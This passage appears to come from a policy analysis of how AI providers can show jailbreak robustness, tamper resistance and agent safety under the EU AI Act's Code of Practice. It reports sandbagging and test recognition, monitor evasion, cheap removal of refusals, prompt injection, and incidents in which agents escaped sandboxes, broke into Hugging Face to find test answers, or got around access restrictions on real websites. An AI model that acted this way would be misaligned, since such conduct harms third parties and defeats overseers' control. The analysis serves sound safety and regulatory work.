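Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 1,000 random jailbreaks each. It is tempting to read this as a failure rate of zero, but a small failure rate would often produce the same result. If each trial is independent and fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − *p*)^1000. The highest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time comes from:

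(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

A rate of 0.3% sounds low until someone tries repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries would be:

1 − (1 − 0.003)^200 ≈ 0.45

So even if no attack succeeds in 1,000 trials, an attacker who makes 200 similar attempts could still have up to a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes.

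| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Upper limit on the chance of at least one success in 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 120,000 | 0.0025% | 0.5% |

In the worked example, the provider could let no more than 0.5% of attackers succeed. A test with no failures in 1,000 trials is not enough to show this, because the 0.3% upper bound it gives applies to each try, not each attacker. If attackers make 200 tries each, up to 45% of them might succeed, 90 times the limit. The provider would need about 120,000 trials without a failure to show that it meets the limit. That number is realistic for automated testing, since FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts in total, but paying skilled people to make that many attempts is not feasible.

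In FAR.AI's study, each trial tested a whole jailbreak against many requests, so the 0.3% is an upper limit on the share of possible combinations that are universal. With more than 100 million combinations, the sample could have missed 300,000 or more universal jailbreaks. This is not an estimate, because the true number could also be zero.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Random search broke Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.8% of the time and the expert broke it 46% of the time, so a limit calculated from random attacks is a poor guide to what an expert could do. Adding the 500 expert-guided jailbreaks doesn't solve this, because one person chose them and they are not a random sample of what experts might try. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, because if half of the 1,000 jailbreaks were small variations on the other half, the tester would have learned little more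 than from 500.

Missed successes weaken the result further. If the judges would notice only half of the universal jailbreaks they saw, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

FAR.AI handles this uncertainty by estimating a minimum cost of attack. If a universal jailbreak exists for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would spend at least $14,200 finding it. The calculation gives the same figure for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where random search also found nothing. The figure therefore reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any model's safeguards, and it doesn't show that the four models are equally safe in biology. A criminal group could probably afford $14,200, and a government certainly could.

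A provider whose tests find no successful attack should report the number of trials, the upper limit on the attack success rate that those trials support, and the kinds of attack tested. It should report results separately for skilled attackers who adapt their methods, including the hours they spent, which are more informative than the number of attempts. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether "no universal jailbreak found" describes a serious test or a short one.

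### When automated judges make mistakes

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a broader test in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, from violent crime to defamation. The models received each request once in plain form and again inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% with jailbreaks.

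The increase was largest for requests that models usually refuse when stated plainly. Unsafe responses about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. For sexual content, where models were already less strict, the rate fell slightly. A low rate on plain requests can therefore poorly predict a model's behavior under attack, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

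Results also varied widely around the average. The three smallest models became about 21 percentage points less safe under attack, while three larger ones, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, appeared to become safer. Maple and colleagues suggest that these larger models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, failed to understand the altered requests, or given disguised answers that the judges couldn't read.

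Other evidence suggests that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result is unlikely to reflect real robustness. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), published in May, reported attack success rates of 98% to 100% against the model in every domain. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes. FAR.AI also used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its July study. MLCommons used a fixed set of single-message attacks, which this model evidently resists better than other attacks. A provider could make the same model look safe or unsafe by choosing which set of attacks to run.

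The automated judges' errors are a more basic problem. When Maple and colleagues compared the judges with human labels, the judges passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, a model that never gave an unsafe response would still score 37.9% unsafe. Yet the models averaged only 18.65% under attack, so the judges must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the comparison with human labels. Because nobody knows how much smaller, the published error rates can't be used to correct the 18.65% figure.

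Maple and colleagues accept that the absolute rates are imprecise and recommend using the benchmark to compare models. Comparison helps only if the judges make similar errors for every model, and they may not, because some models write longer or more unusual answers than others. Human labels aren't perfect either. One person labelled most of the responses in the comparison set. In FAR.AI's study, reviewers rechecked 74 successful jailbreaks that the judges seemed to have missed and decided that the original human label was wrong in 16.

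FAR.AI's judges missed many successful attacks and rarely raised false alarms, so its counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. MLCommons' judges raised many false alarms, which could make a model look less safe than it is. A provider that wants its model to look safe has an incentive to choose a judge that misses successful attacks. To guard against this, the provider should choose a judge and publish its error rates before seeing the results for its own model.

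The benchmark covers only part of what Article 55 requires. Most of its categories, such as hate and defamation, are not among the Code's four specified risks. It doesn't test multi-turn conversations, models that use tools, or attacks that change a model's parameters. A good score would be some evidence of general safety, but a provider couldn't use it to show that its model resists someone trying to build a weapon.

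### Models that recognise tests or hold back

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. Advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Some may also perform below their ability without disclosing it, which researchers call sandbagging.

Both problems can make a model look safer than it is. If the model performs below its ability in a capability test, the provider will underestimate what an attacker could gain. If it recognises a test of its safeguards and refuses more carefully than usual, the provider will underestimate how often attacks succeed. A separate classifier that screens requests is less exposed to test recognition, because the main model doesn't control what the classifier blocks. Test recognition is therefore most worrying for safeguards that depend on the model's behaviour, and for the risk of losing control of the model.

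GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the clearest recent case. According to Transformer, it mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The true difference may be larger, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this undermined its tests, which Transformer called "somewhat useless".

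OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, though most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told the models to do so. The company had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and its evaluations suggested that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. These results are somewhat reassuring, but Astra often notices when it is being evaluated. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

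Holding back can be harder to notice than refusing. Suppose a provider's next risk tier starts at 50% on a hacking test, and a model that could solve 60% of the tasks solves only 40% because it recognises the test. The provider would place the model in too low a tier and might release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have little chance of catching the model deliberately underperforming on a test if the reasoning didn't mention the test. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, has said there is currently no good substitute for such monitoring. A provider that relies on a low capability score therefore has to explain why it believes the model was trying to do well.

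Appendix 3.2 requires the provider to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. It suggests giving the model more computing time, better tools and different prompts, and fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning is particularly useful because if a little training on similar tasks raises a model's score sharply, the model may have had the ability all along. But it could also have learned something new, and a score that doesn't improve doesn't rule out sandbagging.

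A provider could also present the same problem to the model in three ways, as a dangerous-capability test, as ordinary customer work and as an exercise with no stated purpose, and compare the scores. This catches only behaviour that depends on differences the testers thought to vary. The Code's requirement that tests match the tools and setting of expected use also helps, because a realistic test contains fewer signs that it is a test. A provider that hosts its model can also compare test results with the model's behaviour in real traffic after release.

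None of these techniques can yet rule out sandbagging in a model that conceals it well. Measure 4.1 covers this case by requiring the safety margin to account for uncertainties, including under-elicitation. A provider whose model often recognises tests should therefore use a larger margin than it did for earlier models, even if the new test scores are better.

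## Models that others can download or fine-tune

A provider that publishes its model's weights (parameters) gives up every safeguard that runs on its own systems, such as classifiers and account bans. It also cannot recall the model, as *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes. If someone finds a serious weakness, the provider can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

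Under Measure 5.1 of the Code, a provider must consider its "release and distribution strategy" when deciding whether its safeguards are robust enough. Samwald and colleagues list a model's "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk. Measure 4.2 may require a recall, but the provider of an open-weight model can only stop distributing new copies, so it has to get the decision right before release.

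### How cheaply attackers can remove refusals

Refusal training stays with the downloaded model, but further training can undo it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, an attack can look successful even when it leaves the model too damaged to be of much use to an attacker. One model's score, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

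The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly a model answered dangerous requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The 21 models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, but larger ones do not seem safer. In a preliminary test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, so a customer can do some of this damage by accident.

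Removing a model's protections by fine-tuning costs little, even for large models. Researchers who evaluated Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, removed its protections in a $500 fine-tuning experiment, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that attacks requiring no training get past defences designed to resist fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. The paper proposes a training method that makes both fine-tuning and training-free attacks less successful. One training-free attack, abliteration, suppresses the model's internal tendency to refuse. In a pilot test by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, abliterated models had almost no guardrails left.

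Some open-weight models have weak safeguards to begin with, so an attacker has little to remove. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July 2026. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Its developer, Moonshot, planned to release the weights four days after the assessment (Forkast, 2026) and has since done so.

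For an open-weight model, testing the helpful-only version matters most, because anyone with a few hundred dollars can probably make that version. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, provides tools for this test. They remove a model's safeguards and measure the model's knowledge, how often it complies with dangerous requests and how good its answers are.

### Fine-tuning services for closed models

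Providers of closed models face a similar attack if they let customers fine-tune those models. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked the most powerful models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could then fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. A fine-tuning job cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. The fine-tuning services for the OpenAI and Anthropic models checked the training data for harmful content, but the researchers got past the checks. Google's service had no such checks. The resulting models gave detailed answers to nearly any harmful request, and three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge kept roughly their original scores. In separate experiments on two small open-weight models, as few as ten harmful examples removed almost all refusals.

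Murphy and colleagues conclude that a company releasing any fine-tunable model should assume it is also releasing an "evil twin", as capable as the original but willing to help with anything. This is fair for an open-weight release but overstates the risk for a hosted service, where the provider still runs the fine-tuned model and can screen requests and answers and ban the customer. The provider loses this protection only if it leaves fine-tuned models out of its usual monitoring.

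The models in that study are also old, and checks may have improved since. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejects a whole fine-tuning job if it flags a single example as harmful. This policy makes attacks harder, but a provider that relies on it under the Code should show how often skilled attackers get past it.

### Training a model to resist tampering

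Researchers often try to make refusals harder to remove by simulating tampering during safety training, so that the model learns parameters that make later tampering less effective. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, one such method, TAR, reduced a Llama model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But it also reduced the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

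The researchers themselves also applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then tested two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weaker attack that allowed at most 64 training steps and very little harmful data. With carefully chosen settings, Booster cut one model's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and the TAR version cut another's from 0.39 to 0.22. Neither kept the score below 0.82 against a full-strength attack. Booster might therefore help a customer who accidentally includes some harmful data, but it won't stop someone who wants to remove the model's refusals.

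Developers' claims about tamper resistance also need checking. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers proposing tamper-resistance defences often report that the defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. Independent testers have found that the best defences survive only several hundred steps.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

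Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. Data filtering removes the dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this approach on several 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. It measured their knowledge of less dangerous biology topics as a proxy for real weapons knowledge.

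The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a blocklist of words and keeps any document with fewer than two matches, which is more than 90% of the data. In the second, a small classifier checks the rest and removes those it labels dangerous. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more matches, about 8% of the main training documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

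The filtered models knew much less about the target topics and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated ones. They also resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing costs would not deter anyone. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data could be the real obstacle. The datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and data about actual weapons would be harder to obtain. The need for such data would deter many individuals but not a government.

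Filtering also has a serious weakness. A filtered model can use the missing information if someone gives it a document containing it, and many models now search the web. The researchers point out that a person could read the same documents directly, so the model may add little, but it could still help by explaining and combining them. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics, made such documents much less useful to the model. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. Training the models on deliberately false biology did not help much either.

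#### Removing words and suppressing knowledge

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard useful text along with the dangerous parts or keep both. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned medicine about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

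Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, the model with the stronger form of token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents had trouble distinguishing medical questions from ordinary requests. The token-filtering result is evidence against some researchers' concern that a model must know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions on it. A provider could therefore combine token filtering with refusal training.

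*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The paper measures how much medical text an attacker would need for fine-tuning before the model could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table compares this amount for DETER, filtering alone, and filtering followed by "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training.

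| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, suppression made the attack about 20 times as long. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the attack still needed only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's original training text. An attacker could process that much very quickly.

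Filtering failed here after 0.1 million tokens, while the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 305 million, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well much smaller models predicted medical text in general, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether its models could answer specific questions about biology. A provider that reports its model's tamper resistance should therefore say exactly which ability it tested, and check that an attacker would need that ability.

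None of these methods has been shown to work on a model near the frontier. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the three studies. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Of the Code's four specified risks, chemical and biological weapons depend most on that kind of precise knowledge. Filtering would probably do much less against hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, or manipulation, which draws on the same language skills as any persuasive writing.

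### What the open-source exemptions cover

The Act is more lenient towards free and open-source models, but only if they pose no systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's documentation commitments do not apply to such models. If a model does pose systemic risk, its provider must meet those commitments and all of Article 55, whatever the model's licence.

Commitment 6 of the Code requires providers to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. A separate exemption covers any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. The commitment also ends for any model once its provider publishes the weights.

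As open-weight models improve, this exemption will cover more closed models. The Code does not specify how to compare models with different strengths. A closed model might be worse than a downloadable one at programming but better at biology, and leaving it unprotected would be risky. Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity, has no matching exemption, so a provider exempt under the Code may still have to protect its model under the Act.

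### Can a dangerous open-weight model comply?

There is a strong case against releasing an open-weight model that reaches a risk tier at which it could give significant help with a biological weapon. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, and no published method does so reliably without badly damaging the model. The safety margin must also allow for people disabling the safeguards, which is close to certain for an open-weight model.

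The worked example from earlier shows what this means. If every attacker can remove the safeguards, the break rate is 100%. With 50 attackers a year and a target of 0.005 expected disasters, the most that the model may raise each attacker's chance of causing one, *r*, comes from:

50 × 1 × *r* ≤ 0.005, so *r* ≤ 0.0001

That is 0.01 percentage points, 1/200 of the 2 points in the original example. The provider would have to show that its model gives attackers almost no help, even though the model has reached a tier defined by how much it can help them.

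Nothing in the Code bans the release of weights, and several passages are written on the assumption that it will happen. Measure 5.1 lists "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as a possible safeguard, which implies that a provider may publish them later. The provider could host the model for some months, give defenders time to fix the software flaws that the model can find, and then argue that publication would add less risk. The Code supports this argument by listing the balance between attack and defence as a factor in risk. Alternatively, the provider could publish a version trained on filtered data that does not reach the tier even after testers fine-tune it.

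Both routes are open in principle, but neither relies on safeguards surviving in the downloaded model. The provider has to show that the risk is acceptable once the safeguards are gone. For cyber offence, a delay might be enough if defenders used it well. For biological weapons, a delay would help much less, because people cannot patch their vulnerability to a disease as they can patch software. On present evidence, an open-weight model that gives significant help with biological weapons cannot meet Measure 5.1 unless its provider can show that the model adds almost nothing to what attackers already have.

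### "Similar models are already public"

Supporters of open-weight release often argue that if attackers can already download a model that gives them the same help, they gain little from another one, while legitimate users gain privacy, customisation and the freedom to study how the model works. The Code leaves some room for this view, since Measure 3.1 suggests that providers study the capabilities of other models on the market, and Measure 4.1 concerns the risks that stem from the provider's own model.

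The legal definition of systemic risk is less helpful to these providers. A model that matches the most advanced models has "high-impact capabilities", so it can pose systemic risk without surpassing those that already exist. The definition does help a provider whose model has fallen well behind the most advanced ones.

In Commitment 6, the drafters included an exemption based on what people can already download, but they included none in Commitment 5, which covers safety mitigations. This suggests that the existence of a similar public model may lower a provider's risk estimate but does not remove the duty to have robust safeguards.

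Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model only if the reference model itself qualifies as safe. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model, including its safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

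For example, a provider could not simply cite Kimi K3 as a comparison. The model came out after July 2025, so it would need an acceptable risk assessment and a Model Report to qualify. Even then, the government testers' findings would be a reason to doubt that its cyber risk is acceptable. Models from before July 2025 qualify more easily, but most are now too weak to be useful comparisons, because the new model's benchmark scores can be only slightly higher than theirs.

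The provider would also struggle to use its hosted model as the reference for an open-weight version of that model. The two would have identical capabilities, but the open version would lack the classifiers and account monitoring. Appendix 2 rules out known differences in safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

A successful comparison with a reference model exempts the provider from outside evaluation and from some reporting and publication duties, but not from Measures 4.1 and 5.1. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another or meet the requirements it had skipped. By then, people may have downloaded the provider's model many thousands of times.

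The marginal-risk argument can also fail in practice, because if each developer compares its model only with the last one released, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing. The argument is sound when a model adds no risk, but the first developer to release a model with a higher level of risk cannot rely on it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models may be only months behind the best closed models. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) put the lag at usually six to twelve months, while Hossain and colleagues (2026) put it at only several months for the most advanced models.

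GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by six to twelve months, one could match its hacking results between March and September 2027. AISI obtained those results with the model's safeguards off, which is the realistic case for a downloadable model. The estimate is rough because the lag differs between tests and developers may withhold their strongest models.

Among the main open-weight developers, Mistral has signed the Code, so it will have to use the Code's terms to justify releasing any model with systemic risk. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed by September 2026, but Article 55 still applies to any such model they put on the EU market.

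Enforcement will be difficult. The AI Office can order a recall, but copies people have already downloaded will remain in use. If a developer's terms exclude the EU, responsibility for the model's systemic risks would also pass to any European company that builds the model into a product, and that company could do nothing about other copies.

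## Safeguards and incident reports for AI agents

An AI agent opens web pages, runs code, fills in forms and sends messages on its own, often for hours without anyone checking each step. Jailbreak tests check whether a malicious user can get the model's help, but an agent can cause harm even when all its users are honest. It may follow an instruction that an outsider planted in something it reads, or choose a harmful way to complete a legitimate task.

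*Regulating AI Agents* describes a low-stakes example in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. The business lost money, partly because Claude gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better there, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

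A language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page as one long text, and has to work out which parts are instructions to follow. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the content an agent reads. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, one of the emails may contain an instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address.

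Developers can train the model on examples of planted instructions and reward it for ignoring them, but this generalises as imperfectly as refusal training does.

A detector can screen what the agent reads or check each action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built it to catch the model's own misbehaviour, but checking actions should also help against prompt injection, because an unauthorised payment looks much the same whatever caused it.

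Permission limits restrict what the agent can do. An agent that can read email but not send it cannot forward the invoices, even if the planted instruction fools it completely. That makes permission limits the most dependable defence against prompt injection, though they make the agent less useful. They also depend on the software that enforces them, which very capable models can sometimes break.

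The agent can also ask a person to confirm risky steps, such as payments. This works only if the person reads the request, and someone who approves fifty harmless actions a day may well approve the next one without reading it.

Account monitoring helps against jailbreaks but does little when an attacker hijacks a user's agent, because the attacker needs no account with the provider and the harmful activity comes from the victim's account.

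A planted instruction can also come from another agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents, and it is now training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. A human attacker could write a message similar to the second agent's.

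### How low rates add up

Prompt injection, like jailbreaking, is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. If each planted instruction had an independent 1% chance of taking over an agent (an invented figure), the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10% for ten instructions and 63% for a hundred. If the developer cut the rate to 0.1%, that chance would fall to about 10% for a hundred instructions, but it would still be about 63% for a thousand.

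An attacker can also reach many agents at once. If 100,000 agents read the same page containing malicious instructions and 0.1% follow them, the attacker takes over about 100 agents without choosing a victim. Attackers can sign up for the same agent, try different wordings and publish only the one that works best, so real attacks may succeed much more often than the average attack in a test. A provider should therefore report how often the best attack worked, how many attempts testers needed to find it, and what the agent had permission to do.

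An agent's own harmful choices add up in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that public models have. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

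That is 21% of runs. If every run carried the same risk, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one such action. Because there were only 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a much lower rate. Anthropic searched its own records, about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a million similar runs would produce around 21 incidents. A fourth case was later found in transcripts that the search had missed.

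The two rates differ by a factor of almost 10,000, partly because the institute counted any out-of-scope action that affected real people, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. Even so, a provider cannot assume that a rate measured with one set of tools and tasks holds for another.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Researchers have studied agents' harmful choices in simulations. Anthropic has collected cases in which an agent alters records, hides a code change, mislabels a transcript or coaches a person acting for it. In 2026, several developers had to report agents that had acted against real organisations.

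Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

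Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

A wrongly submitted form could still do serious harm. For example, if an agent sent the police a false tip, detectives might investigate an innocent person.

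In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Its training had failed, since a fee or a missing access token should have made it stop and ask. The technical limits were weak too, because an agent could get around the fetching tool's rules with a shortened link.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That should prevent a repeat during testing, but it makes the tests less realistic. Customers will use these agents on the open web, where they may behave worse than they did offline.

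### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents running on its models could exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

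The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave each other notes on an internal service that supplies software packages, and reach the internet through it. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advises that they do not need to stop it. |
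| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have gained administrator control of the package service, and takes it offline. |
| 7–8 July | Cyber evaluations resume. Agents rebuild their message board and regain internet access. |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into its production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure starts a new investigation. |
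| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have had much worse consequences.

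Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research examined the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

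The test contributed to the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but believed the grading software would also check how they had got it. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents recognised that what was happening was unethical and refused to join in, but others carried on.

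#### Which safeguards failed

The sandbox failed first. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet but let them use the package service, which had internet access. The agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to get out.

OpenAI had also left out several safeguards that protect its commercial products. It had switched off the cyber classifiers because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. The test also lacked the usual system prompt, the automated review of the agents' actions, and the monitors that read the models' written reasoning. OpenAI already used those monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work.

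OpenAI later measured how much some of these safeguards would have helped. ChatGPT's normal system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

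OpenAI staff also missed several chances to act. Some saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but those who handled the July compromise did not realise what the message board meant. The day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Only on 20 July did OpenAI realise that its own agents had carried out the attack, when it found that they held credentials Hugging Face had already replaced.

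OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported in November that monitoring covered all internal tool use, and that the incident had shown isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

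### Which duty covers which failure

| Failure | Under the Code | Under Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant hides instructions in a CV to raise their score | Too small to be a systemic risk | Paragraph 5 applies from December 2027 |
| A planted instruction makes a personal assistant forward private emails | Usually too small | Does not apply, because the assistant is not normally a high-risk system |
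| An agent breaks into another company's systems on its own initiative | Loss of control, and possibly cyber offence | Applies only if the agent is part of a high-risk system |
| An agent sends the police a false tip | "Lawlessness", a possible source of systemic risk | Applies only if the agent is part of a high-risk system |

The Hugging Face intrusion fits the Code's definition of loss of control well, since Samwald and colleagues name misalignment with human intent as a possible cause. It fits the definition of cyber offence less well, because that definition covers the risk of "enabling" large-scale attacks, and its main example is a model that lowers the barriers for malicious actors. This incident involved no malicious actor. Still, a model that can carry out such an intrusion alone could also do it for a criminal, so the incident is strong evidence about both risks.

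How a provider classifies an incident affects which safeguards it considers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem and later concluded that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it. A company that stopped at the first explanation might fix its sandbox but not the model's behaviour.

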